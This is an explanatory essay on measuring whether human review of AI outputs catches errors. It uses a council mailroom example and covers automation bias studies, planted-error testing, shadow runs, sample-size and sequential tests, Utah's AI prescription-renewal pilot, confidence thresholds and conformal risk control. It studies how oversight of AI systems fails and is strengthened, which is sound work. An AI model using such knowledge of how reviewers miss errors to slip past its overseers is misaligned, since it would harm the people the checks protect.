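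A newer trial used a real system with an error rate close to that of the council's AI. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings while shown an AI's prediction, which was wrong in 120 of them. In those 120, they reached the correct diagnosis in 26 (21.7%) and gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93.

The pathologists had also read the cases unaided, and in 81 of the 93 they had already been wrong. The AI's advice changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 12 cases, so automation bias was less severe than it first appears. Telling the pathologists to be more sceptical of the software would have helped little with the 81 cases they had already got wrong.

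*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) also separates errors due to difficult cases from errors due to the AI's influence. On cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians working alone were right 62% of the time, and clinicians who saw its output were right 50% of the time. On these figures, difficulty accounts for 38 percentage points of the second group's 50% error rate and the AI's influence for the other 12, though the confidence intervals are wide.

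Some studies report results that are easy to mistake for a catch rate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in an image was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so this doesn't mean that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate but made the resulting errors larger.

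Reviewers did much better in other settings. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and all but the least experienced of six physicians removed the passage. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an AI's responses, and the cardiologists who oversaw the AI caught most of them.

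The most likely explanation for the gap is that some reviewers have their own way of knowing the answer. A doctor can tell from the patient's record that nobody applied a splint, whereas a pathologist has the same ambiguous image as the AI. Omissions are hard to spot even with good information, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page.

A mail clerk is closer to the doctor, since anyone who reads a message about school meals can see that it doesn't belong in the parking office. But the clerk has to read the message and then act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. So if approving an office takes one click and changing it means searching a list of twelve, the council should expect fewer corrections.

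The setting of an experiment matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used paid online participants with little reason to care about the result. The council's clerks are experts at sorting mail, so they may be less prone to automation bias, but few experts in these studies did the same task 500 times a day.

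Checking the 300 flagged messages is worth the cost at any catch rate above about 13%, so even the pathologists' 21.7% would be enough. But at 21.7%, an urgent message would still go astray about every six working days, only slightly less often than with no checks. A council could therefore be wrong to rely on a review even if it is worth its cost.

### When a person makes the result worse

A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, which the break-even formula ignores. At a 70% catch rate, the council's clerks would fix 140 misrouted messages a day. If they also redirected 1.4% of the 9,800 messages the AI had routed correctly, they would create about 140 new errors and cancel the gain. This could easily happen, since the sorters misrouted 3% of the mail when they worked without the AI, though people are probably less likely to overrule a correct suggestion than to misroute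 mail on their own.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how often people at the US Military Academy and members of the general public were misled by wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. Wrong advice misled one group in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they were misled.

The main historical evidence on the combined effect is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations where the person was better and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the overall effect disappeared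 when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same team later repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers. They again found that people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations, but that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step, which they describe as a sanity check.

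The results vary too much between experiments for either average to predict what will happen in one mailroom, but they make it risky to assume that adding a person to a good system improves it. In the lung trial, for example, the counts imply that the pathologists were still wrong in about 460 readings with the AI's help, nearly four times the number of errors in the AI's displayed predictions. The pathologists rejected far more correct predictions than incorrect ones.

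A better AI can also lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. An organisation whose reviewers caught 70% of errors when its software was wrong 10% of the time therefore shouldn't expect them to catch 70% once the software is wrong only 2% of the time.

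### Recruiters who believed they were reviewing

A catch rate can also be high for some outputs and almost zero for others. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, covers employers who used software to score job applicants. Most thought the software only supported their decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and picked the candidates themselves. The ICO found that, in practice, employers were using the software to make solely automated decisions.

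In its case study, the software rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but gives the green candidates a real review first, looks at some of the amber ones, and rejects the red ones after only a glance.

The managers are checking the wrong applications to catch errors that hurt applicants. If the software underrates a good candidate, the application gets a red score, nobody reads it, and the candidate has no way of knowing that. If it overrates a weak candidate, an interview will probably expose the mistake. The employer could truthfully report that managers overrule the software quite often, even if they catch none of its wrongful rejections.

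The council's clerks might likewise read messages the AI marks for the housing office carefully, because mistakes there cause trouble, but barely check those it marks as spam. The council therefore needs to measure the catch rate for each kind of output, especially those that nobody opens afterwards.

### Planting errors in the queue

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to give reviewers known errors and count how many they find. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments, then shows screeners whether they found or missed the item. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends this technique to keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare.

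The council could copy messages it has already answered, assign each copy to the kind of wrong office the AI tends to choose, and mix the copies into the clerks' queue. Missing one would not delay anyone's answer. The clerks should know that some messages contain planted errors, but not which ones. If the clerks catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. With only 20 planted errors, the uncertainty is about 20 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish good review from mediocre review. The council would also need to test urgent messages separately, since the catch rate for parking permits is little evidence of the rate for gas leaks.

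The measured catch rate can be too high because frequent planted errors lead clerks to find more mistakes than usual and pay closer attention, or because planted errors are easier to spot than the AI's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a ratio that detects the second problem: the share of the system's own errors that the reviewer misses, divided by the share of independently planted errors the reviewer misses. A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer's blind spots are unrelated to the system's. To calculate the ratio, the council would have a second person carefully recheck a sample of the messages the clerks had handled. If the clerks missed 30% of the planted errors but 45% of the AI's own, the ratio would be 1.5, and the catch rate to use in the formula would be 55%.

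An easier test, which needs no planted errors, is to count how often a reviewer overrules the AI. If 2% of the AI's messages contain mistakes, a clerk who checks 500 messages a day and catches 70% of the mistakes should overrule it about seven times a day. The chance of such a clerk going a whole day without overruling it is less than one in a thousand. Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing its output, even if the documented process requires review.

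Override rates are harder to interpret when nobody has measured the error rate. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to EDPS. The officers could be catching every error if the system is wrong in 5% of cases, but if it is wrong in 20%, they miss at least three-quarters of its errors.

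### Does review protect anyone?

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that the policies do harm. In his view, people mostly can't perform the required oversight, but the policies still reassure the public. This lets agencies adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit the justification to democratic review.

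Doctors have made similar arguments. In The Lancet in June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues wrote that human-in-the-loop oversight in health care "functions more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection" (quoted in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*). They blame clinicians' limited time and automation bias, and want the organisations that design and deploy the tools to bear more of the liability. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule harmless after an AI tool has flagged it as suspicious. Agreeing with the tool may lead to a needless biopsy, but overriding it means writing a justification and being exposed if the tool turns out to be right. Under those incentives, some doctors will agree with the tool even when they think it is wrong.

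Defenders of review reply that these are failures of design. EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier research: the reviewer needs a means of intervening, the information to judge the output, real authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. Any of these can be missing while the review formally continues. Advisers in Poland's employment offices could formally override a system that sorted job seekers, but some managers discouraged or prohibited it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, targets for the number of notices led many employees to process them without proper review. Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* gives a similar list for hospitals that includes time to assess the output.

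The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* sets out working arrangements to meet these conditions. Under it, reviewers have a maximum workload per shift, do nothing else while reviewing, and can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The organisation tracks how many errors they detect and how often they override the system, inserts test anomalies where this is safe, and periodically has reviewers decide without the software.

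Such a review costs more. If it doubled the cost of a check to 0.80 euros, the break-even error rate for ordinary mail would rise to 28.6%, but checking the 300 flagged messages would cost 240 euros and still recover 630. The defenders' reply is therefore strongest for a small number of important outputs and weakest for the high-volume approval that Green and the doctors have most reason to distrust.

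The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. The EDPS checklist warns that oversight can't replace sound design, and that a system needing frequent intervention to avoid harm shouldn't be used until its owners have fixed it. Green would agree. A low catch rate therefore doesn't justify running a dangerous system without review, since it may be better not to use the system at all.

Defenders also argue that review keeps someone answerable, but a clerk is a poor person to hold responsible for an AI that somebody else bought and configured. Ghanem argues that accountability requires a named person who owns the specification, answers for the system and can stop it, and that nobody has to approve individual actions for this to work. In the council, that person could be the head of the mailroom, who would have to explain why the filter flags 300 messages and what happened to the urgent one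 it missed.

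## The evidence needed before individual checks stop

All the estimates for the council so far assume that its AI misroutes 2% of the mail. The council has to measure the actual error rate on its own mail, because the vendor tested the software on other people's letters. It has to do this while the sorters are still doing the job, so that the AI's mistakes can't delay anyone's answer.

The organization should also decide what result would be good enough before seeing any results. A manager who has already planned the savings and then learns that the AI is wrong 2.8% of the time will probably find reasons to accept that error rate.

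### Target, shadow run and release

An obvious target for ordinary mail is a misrouting rate below the human sorters' 3%. Urgent messages need a separate, stricter target because a mistake with them does far more harm.

The council then does a shadow run, a trial on live cases in which nobody uses the AI's outputs. The AI picks an office for every incoming message and the software records the choice, but the sorters route the mail as usual without seeing it. If they saw the AI's choices, some would follow them, and the council could no longer tell how well either does alone. The run should last several weeks, because the mail in the week after the tax bills go out differs from the mail in August.

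The council can compare the AI's choices with those the sorters made on the same messages. Many organisations have never measured how often their staff are wrong, so they compare the software with perfection or with an overly generous guess at staff accuracy. The fair comparison is with sorters on an ordinary day, when they are hurried and interrupted, because that is the work the AI would replace.

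If the AI meets the target, the council releases it in stages, starting with perhaps a tenth of the ordinary mail, and keeps the sorters available in case it has to reverse the release. It also writes down the result that would halt the release. For example, it could check 400 released messages and stop if 15 or more went to the wrong office, or if any urgent message did. An AI that was still wrong on 2% of messages would reach that limit of 15 less than one time in fifty, and one that had slipped to 4% would reach it nearly two times in three.

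### Establishing the right answer

To count the AI's errors, the council has to know where each message should have gone. The easiest method is to treat one experienced clerk's choices as correct, but this counts the clerk's mistakes as AI errors. Suppose the clerk is wrong on 3% of messages and the AI on 2%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,600 messages, the AI makes 32 errors, and the clerk wrongly marks about 47 of the AI's correct choices as errors. The AI's measured error rate is then nearly 5%, and the council may reject it even though it makes fewer mistakes than the clerk.

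Agreement can also overstate the AI's accuracy. The council's AI learned from mail that the sorters had routed. If they always wrongly sent complaints about tree roots under the pavement to the parks office instead of the roads office, the AI will do the same, and a clerk with the same habit will agree with it.

A better method is to have two people check each message without seeing the AI's choice or each other's. If they disagree, a third person decides. If each checker is wrong on 3% of messages, they will disagree on about 6%, so the third person reads roughly 95 of the 1,600. Both would pick the same wrong office for one or two messages at most. These estimates assume the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, but a confusing message or a shared habit can lead both to the same mistake, so it helps if the third person comes from one of the receiving offices. The council also needs a written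 rule for messages that two offices could answer.

Reading 1,600 messages twice at 0.40 euros per reading costs 1,280 euros, less than a third of what the council would spend in one day on checking everything.

### How many cases are enough

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and

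upper bound ≈ 3/n.

A run of 100 cases with no errors therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below 3%. The last column of the table gives the chance that a run contains no example of an error that happens once in 1,000 cases.

| Cases checked, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of missing a one-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
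| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The council doesn't expect a clean run on ordinary mail. It wants to show that an AI that is wrong on 2% is better than sorters who are wrong on 3%. It accepts a 5% risk of passing an AI that is no better (a one-sided 5% test) and wants an 80% chance of passing one that really is at 2% (80% power). The required number is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.03 − 0.02)]² ≈ 1,600.

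The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The AI passes if it makes 36 errors or fewer in 1,600 messages. An AI with a 3% error rate would make about 48 on average, and one with a 2% error rate about 32.

This calculation treats the sorters' 3% as known exactly. If the council has to measure that figure in the same trial, it needs about 3,000 messages, with both the AI and the sorters routing all of them.

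Even 3,000 messages are too few to learn much about how the AI handles urgent ones. A sample of 1,600 contains between one and two urgent messages on average, and one such sample in five contains none. The council can instead collect urgent messages from its archive. If the AI routes 150 of them without a mistake, its error rate on such messages is probably below 2%. This is a demanding test, since an AI that misroutes only 0.5% of urgent messages would still fail it more than half the time. The test also covers only messages that somebody recognised as urgent, and the strangely worded ones that everyone missed are probably harder to route.

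### Stopping at the first good result

Suppose the checkers review 100 messages a day, and the manager ends the trial on the first day that the running error rate is 2% or lower. An AI with a true error rate of 3%, no better than the sorters', has a 42% chance of meeting that target on the first day. If it misses, it can still meet the target on a later day, so its overall chance of passing is higher than 42%. If the manager instead waited until 1,600 messages had been checked before looking at the rate, the same AI would have only about a 1% chance of passing.

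Applying even a proper 5% test every day carries more risk than the council had accepted. An AI with a 3% error rate has a 4.8% chance of making no errors in the first 100 messages, which would be enough to pass. The first day alone uses up nearly all the accepted risk, and the tests on the next fifteen days add to it.

A sequential test allows results to be checked daily because it requires stronger evidence to stop early. In the version the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, each case changes a running score according to how much more likely the case is under one hypothesis than the other. For the council's hypotheses of 2% and 3%, the AI gains 1 point for each correct message and loses about 39.5 for each error. With the same risks as before, the AI passes if its score reaches 270 and fails if it drops to −152.

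An AI that makes no errors would pass after 270 messages, and one that starts with four errors in a row would fail at once. On average the test needs about 1,000 messages if the AI's error rate is 2% and about 600 if it is 3%, though an unlucky run can take longer than the fixed trial. The council has to choose this method at the start, because switching to it after a promising week would bias the result in the same way as stopping the trial when the results look good.

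### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying a staged release in a setting with much higher stakes. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a New York startup, would use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* listed better care, lower costs and more capacity for providers among the aims. Prescribing normally requires a licensed professional, but a Utah programme lets the state waive such rules for a trial. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

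A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software compares this with a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new prescription or change a dose. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that patients are charged 4 dollars per renewal and that the list of 190 common medicines excludes injectables and drugs for ADHD and pain management. The pain exclusion can't be complete, since the list includes ibuprofen. The state also excludes all controlled substances.

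Becker's also reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the AI would handle that class alone. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is less strict. Physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients overall before anything reaches a pharmacy. They review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, then 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The list groups its medicines under at least nine headings, so 250 per class would mean physicians reviewed over 2,000 prescriptions before they reached a pharmacy, whereas 250 patients in total works out to an average of 1.3 patients per medicine.

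If physicians found no errors in 250 independent cases, the error rate would probably be below 1.2%, which still allows up to 120 wrong decisions in every 10,000. The bound is looser for wrongful renewals, the errors that matter most, because they can occur only when the AI recommends renewal. It did so in 72% of cases in the pilot's first five months, which would be about 180 of 250. If physicians found no errors in those 180, the error rate among recommended renewals would probably be below about 1.7%.

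Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the contract, cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2%. Four mismatches in 500 are compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to about 1.8%. But urgent care is a different task from renewing a blood-pressure pill, and agreement with one clinician doesn't show that a plan was right. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same consultations, so the plans must have matched in at least 91 of the 95 cases where the diagnoses differed. Different illnesses can call for the same treatment, but the study may also have used a loose definition of a match, and Doctronic's two founders are among its authors. The 99.2% agreement was a reason to run a trial, but it provides very little evidence of how often the AI renews a prescription that it shouldn't.

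The contract also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of it. The state can end the pilot at any time for any reason, but its right to do so isn't tied to any specific result.

### The first five months

The results Utah published in May came from the stage in which physicians approve every prescription renewal. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. The AI referred 28% of all cases to a physician. Physicians considered 69% of those referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

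A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This procedure can only raise the figure, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. If a second physician had questioned 9% of those, both would have approved only about 83% of all renewals. The 3% that neither physician found appropriate is a small share, but it is based on few cases. If it represented 5 cases in 180, the true rate could be nearly 6%.

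The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who checked a recommendation the AI had already made and relied on information it had gathered. A patient's full medical record might show failing kidneys or a new diagnosis that the patient didn't mention. A physician who never sees that record can agree with the AI and be wrong for the same reason. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full record or speak to a clinician, without requiring either.

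About three months into Doctronic's prescription-refill pilot in Utah, the state knew of no serious incidents, and the disagreements that Doctronic had analysed carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office said that it was too early for firm conclusions and that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. It has since begun an independent review. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first stage, though the company had told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). It is unclear what the second stage will involve, because Fierce Healthcare describes a check of 10% of cases but the contract requires a check of every case.

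### The dispute over whether a renewal is low-impact

Doctronic's proposal calls a routine refill a "lower risk patient encounter". Many doctors dispute this, so the pilot isn't a clear example of low-impact work.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned that AI "without physician input" poses serious risks to patients and physicians (quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*). In the same report, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash, which a clinician must then judge to be a side effect of the medicine or not. The American College of Physicians similarly argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

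In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They learned of it only after it went live. They wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who go without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal, that the AI had to pass complex cases to a physician, and that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. These are good reasons not to suspend the first stage, but they don't address the board's worry about the later stages, in which a physician reviews renewals afterwards or not at all.

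The May memorandum makes a better case by comparing the AI with what it would replace. Clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can already extend some prescriptions in an emergency using only dispensing records. Running out of medicine also harms patients, and the memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 people in the United States die each year from not taking their medicines as prescribed. But nobody has good national figures on how carefully doctors review refills, so the comparison lacks a human error rate. The office also concedes that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and that missing information matters most in chronic illness, which the pilot covers.

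The drugs on the list differ too much in risk for a single answer. They include vitamin D and folic acid, but also apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause severe bleeding, and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm. The worst plausible error with vitamin D is small. A wrongly renewed blood thinner can permanently harm someone who felt well and had no reason to question the prescription, so renewing blood thinners fails the tests of impact however rarely the AI is wrong.

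Utah has moved some way towards this view. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide and similar drugs, and asked for screening questions, physician visits and current laboratory values for blood thinners. (Its own description of the list says that it already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.) By November the state had dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A second renewal pilot, run by a company called August AI, grades its roughly 148 medicines by risk and starts with the safer ones, as FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports. Whyte has not changed his mind, and told the Los Angeles Times that AI prescribers should meet the same high standards as humans and that he doubts they can. (Some experts who accept AI prescribing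 want a form of licensing for it.)

Nolla Health's pilot, one of the newer ones, has the pass marks that Doctronic's contract lacks. Its software prescribes acne creams and gels, and a physician reviews the prescriptions before release for the first 100 patients and after release for the next 400. To advance, the software must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", patients who should not get the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

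Fixed gates are an improvement, but 100 patients provide limited evidence. Five disagreements in 100 are compatible with a true rate of 10%. If ten of the 100 patients should be hard stops, catching all ten shows only that the software misses fewer than about 26% of such patients. That may be tolerable for a cream whose usual side effect is dry skin.

### How a test can mislead

A trial with enough cases can still give the wrong answer if those cases differ from the ones the AI will handle later. For example, last year's mail contains no questions about this year's parking zones. A test also becomes too easy if the council drops the messages its two checkers disagreed on, because the AI is most likely to get those wrong. In Utah, patients choose whether to use the service, and the state says it doesn't know how those who use it differ from everyone else. If the early users are mostly healthy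 people who are comfortable with technology, their results may not apply to an eighty-year-old on nine medicines.

Leaked test data has a similar effect. If the council tests its AI on messages from the archive that the vendor used for training, it may reproduce answers it has already seen. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough, because residents write again about the same broken street lamp and quote their earlier message. Testing on mail that arrived after training ended avoids most of this problem, which is another advantage of a shadow run. The archived urgent messages could still have this problem, so they need a separate check.

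A sample can miss rare cases altogether. If one patient in 200 takes a particular heart drug, there is a 29% chance that none of the first 250 patients takes it. A good overall result would then provide no evidence about how the AI handles patients on that drug. An organisation can either collect such cases deliberately or keep reviewing them individually.

Finally, the result applies only to the version that the organisation tested. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whom TechTarget quotes on the Utah pilot, warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz described such a change when he told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications, now that physicians have found many of its referrals too cautious.

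Those overly cautious referrals make up about 9% of all requests, so the tuning could spare many patients a wait. But the physicians' 91% agreement covers only renewals that the AI recommended before the tuning. The additional renewals would come from cases it previously referred, where mistakes are probably more common, and it might also approve some cases that physicians agreed should be referred. Doctronic would need to have physicians review the newly approved kinds of case before release, and to count them separately from the old ones.

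## Releasing confident cases and sending doubtful ones to people

The council can have people check only part of its mail. Routing software usually gives each choice a score for how likely it is to be right, so the council can set a confidence threshold, release every message that scores above it, and send the rest to a clerk.

### Where to set the threshold

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold in 1970, for machines that could either recognise a pattern or reject it and leave it to a person. Under Chow's rule, a case should go to a person if its own chance of error is high enough to justify the cost. Since reviewers miss some errors, the catch rate belongs in the rule too:

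review if chance of error > cost of one review / (catch rate × loss per error).

This applies the break-even formula to one message instead of the average message. For ordinary mail the limit is the same 14.3%, so a clerk should see a message only if the AI is less than 85.7% sure where it belongs. For a message the council knows is urgent, the limit is about 0.011%, so a clerk should read it even if the AI is 99.98% sure.

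Suppose the council chooses a stricter threshold, so that the AI releases 8,000 messages a day and sends 2,000 to clerks. The AI misroutes 64 of the messages it releases (0.8%) and 136 of those it sends to clerks (6.8%). The clerks catch 95 of the 136, which leaves 105 misrouted messages a day instead of 200.

The 2,000 checks nearly halve the errors, but they cost 800 euros and the 95 corrections save only about 380. The average chance of error among the 2,000 messages is less than half the 14.3% limit, so most of them aren't worth checking. If the 400 most doubtful messages contain 80 of the errors, checking only those costs 160 euros and saves 224.

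| Messages checked per day | Errors left | Cost of checks (euros) | Cost of errors left (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| The 400 most doubtful | 144 | 160 | 576 | 736 |
| The 2,000 most doubtful | 105 | 800 | 420 | 1,220 |
| All 10,000 | 60 | 4,000 | 240 | 4,240 |

A stricter threshold is therefore not always better. Checking all 2,000 would pay for itself only if an error cost more than about 8.40 euros. The council may decide that a two-day wait does a resident that much harm, but then it should openly raise its estimate of the loss instead of picking a threshold that feels safe.

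The threshold selects messages for human review by how likely the AI is to be wrong, not by how much harm a mistake would do. If somebody reports a smell of gas beside the car park and the AI is 99% sure that the message is for the parking office, the threshold lets it through. The council should therefore release a message only if it scores above the threshold and the filter for urgent mail hasn't flagged it.

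### Whether the score means what it seems to

Chow's rule requires the real chance of error, which the software's score may not reflect. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so that 90% of the messages scored at 90% go to the right office. If only 80% of them do, the AI is overconfident, and the council releases messages with a 20% chance of error while believing the chance is 10%.

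The council can check this with the results of its shadow run. It sorts the messages into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share that the AI routed correctly. Researchers often summarise the gaps as the expected calibration error, an average weighted by the number of cases in each band. That average can hide a large gap near the threshold, where it matters most. Each band also needs plenty of messages. If the band around 85.7% contains 100 messages and 12 are wrong, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%, so the council can't tell whether the rate is above or below the 14.3% limit.

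Overconfidence is easy to correct as long as the scores put the messages in roughly the right order. If messages scored at 97% turn out to be right 86% of the time, and the council accepts that accuracy, it can set its threshold at 97%. But if the AI scores every message at 98% and 2% of them are wrong, its scores are perfectly calibrated yet useless for deciding which messages a clerk should read.

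If the council's AI is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the simplest way to get a score is to ask the model how sure it is. But its reply is just more generated text and needn't match how often it is wrong. In Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of very hard expert questions, models had to give a percentage confidence with each answer. The models of the time got most questions wrong but usually reported high confidence. The exam included only questions that earlier models had failed, so the result probably exaggerates how overconfident a model would be about parking permits. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that the usual tests encourage guessing because most of them give no more credit for admitting doubt than for a wrong answer.

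Another option is to send the same message to the model ten times, with some randomness in how it answers, and count how often it picks the same office. If it picks housing seven times and social services three times, a clerk should probably check the message. This takes about ten times as much computing, and if the AI writes replies instead of choosing from twelve offices, the software first has to group the replies that mean the same thing. The council would also have to calibrate this score, since agreement shows only that the model is consistent, and a model that has learned to send complaints about tree roots to the wrong office may do so all ten times.

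### Conformal risk control

A threshold may work well on one sample by luck. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee, whatever model produced the scores.

The council first collects n calibration cases, messages whose right office it knows and which the AI didn't see in training. It then picks a limit α for the share of all messages that it is willing to release wrongly. For each possible threshold λ, it works out R(λ), the share of the n cases that score above λ and are wrong. Finally, it takes the lowest λ for which

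n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 1,600 calibration cases and a limit of 1%, the left-hand side is the number of released errors plus one, divided by 1,601. The council can therefore release at most 15 errors. It starts with a threshold so high that it releases nothing, lowers the threshold step by step, and stops just before releasing the sixteenth error.

The formula adds one error to cover the next message, in case it is wrong. If that message comes from the same mix as the calibration cases, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,601. Even with the added error, at most 16 of the 1,601 are released and wrong, so the chance that the next message is one of them is at most 16/1,601, or just under 1%. At 10,000 messages a day, that means an average of no more than 100 released errors a day.

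The method works because raising the threshold can only take messages out of the released group, so the number of released errors never rises. For a limit of 1%, it also needs at least 99 cases. With fewer, the extra error alone exceeds the limit, and the council can't release anything. Poorly calibrated scores don't break the guarantee, but if they also rank the messages badly, the threshold ends up high and most messages go to clerks.

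The guarantee holds only on average over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. The council, however, draws one calibration sample and keeps using it. In nearly half of such samples, the true share of released errors would be above 1%, though rarely above 1.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw similar variation when they applied the method to images of gut polyps, with a limit of 10% on the average share of a polyp that the software missed. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the limit.

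The method also bounds the share of all messages that are released and wrong, not the error rate among released messages. A hundred errors are 1.25% of released messages if the council releases 8,000, but 5% if it releases only 2,000. The share of all messages is the right measure for the council's budget, since 100 errors cost the same either way. But comparing the AI's released work with the sorters' 3% requires the error rate among released messages.

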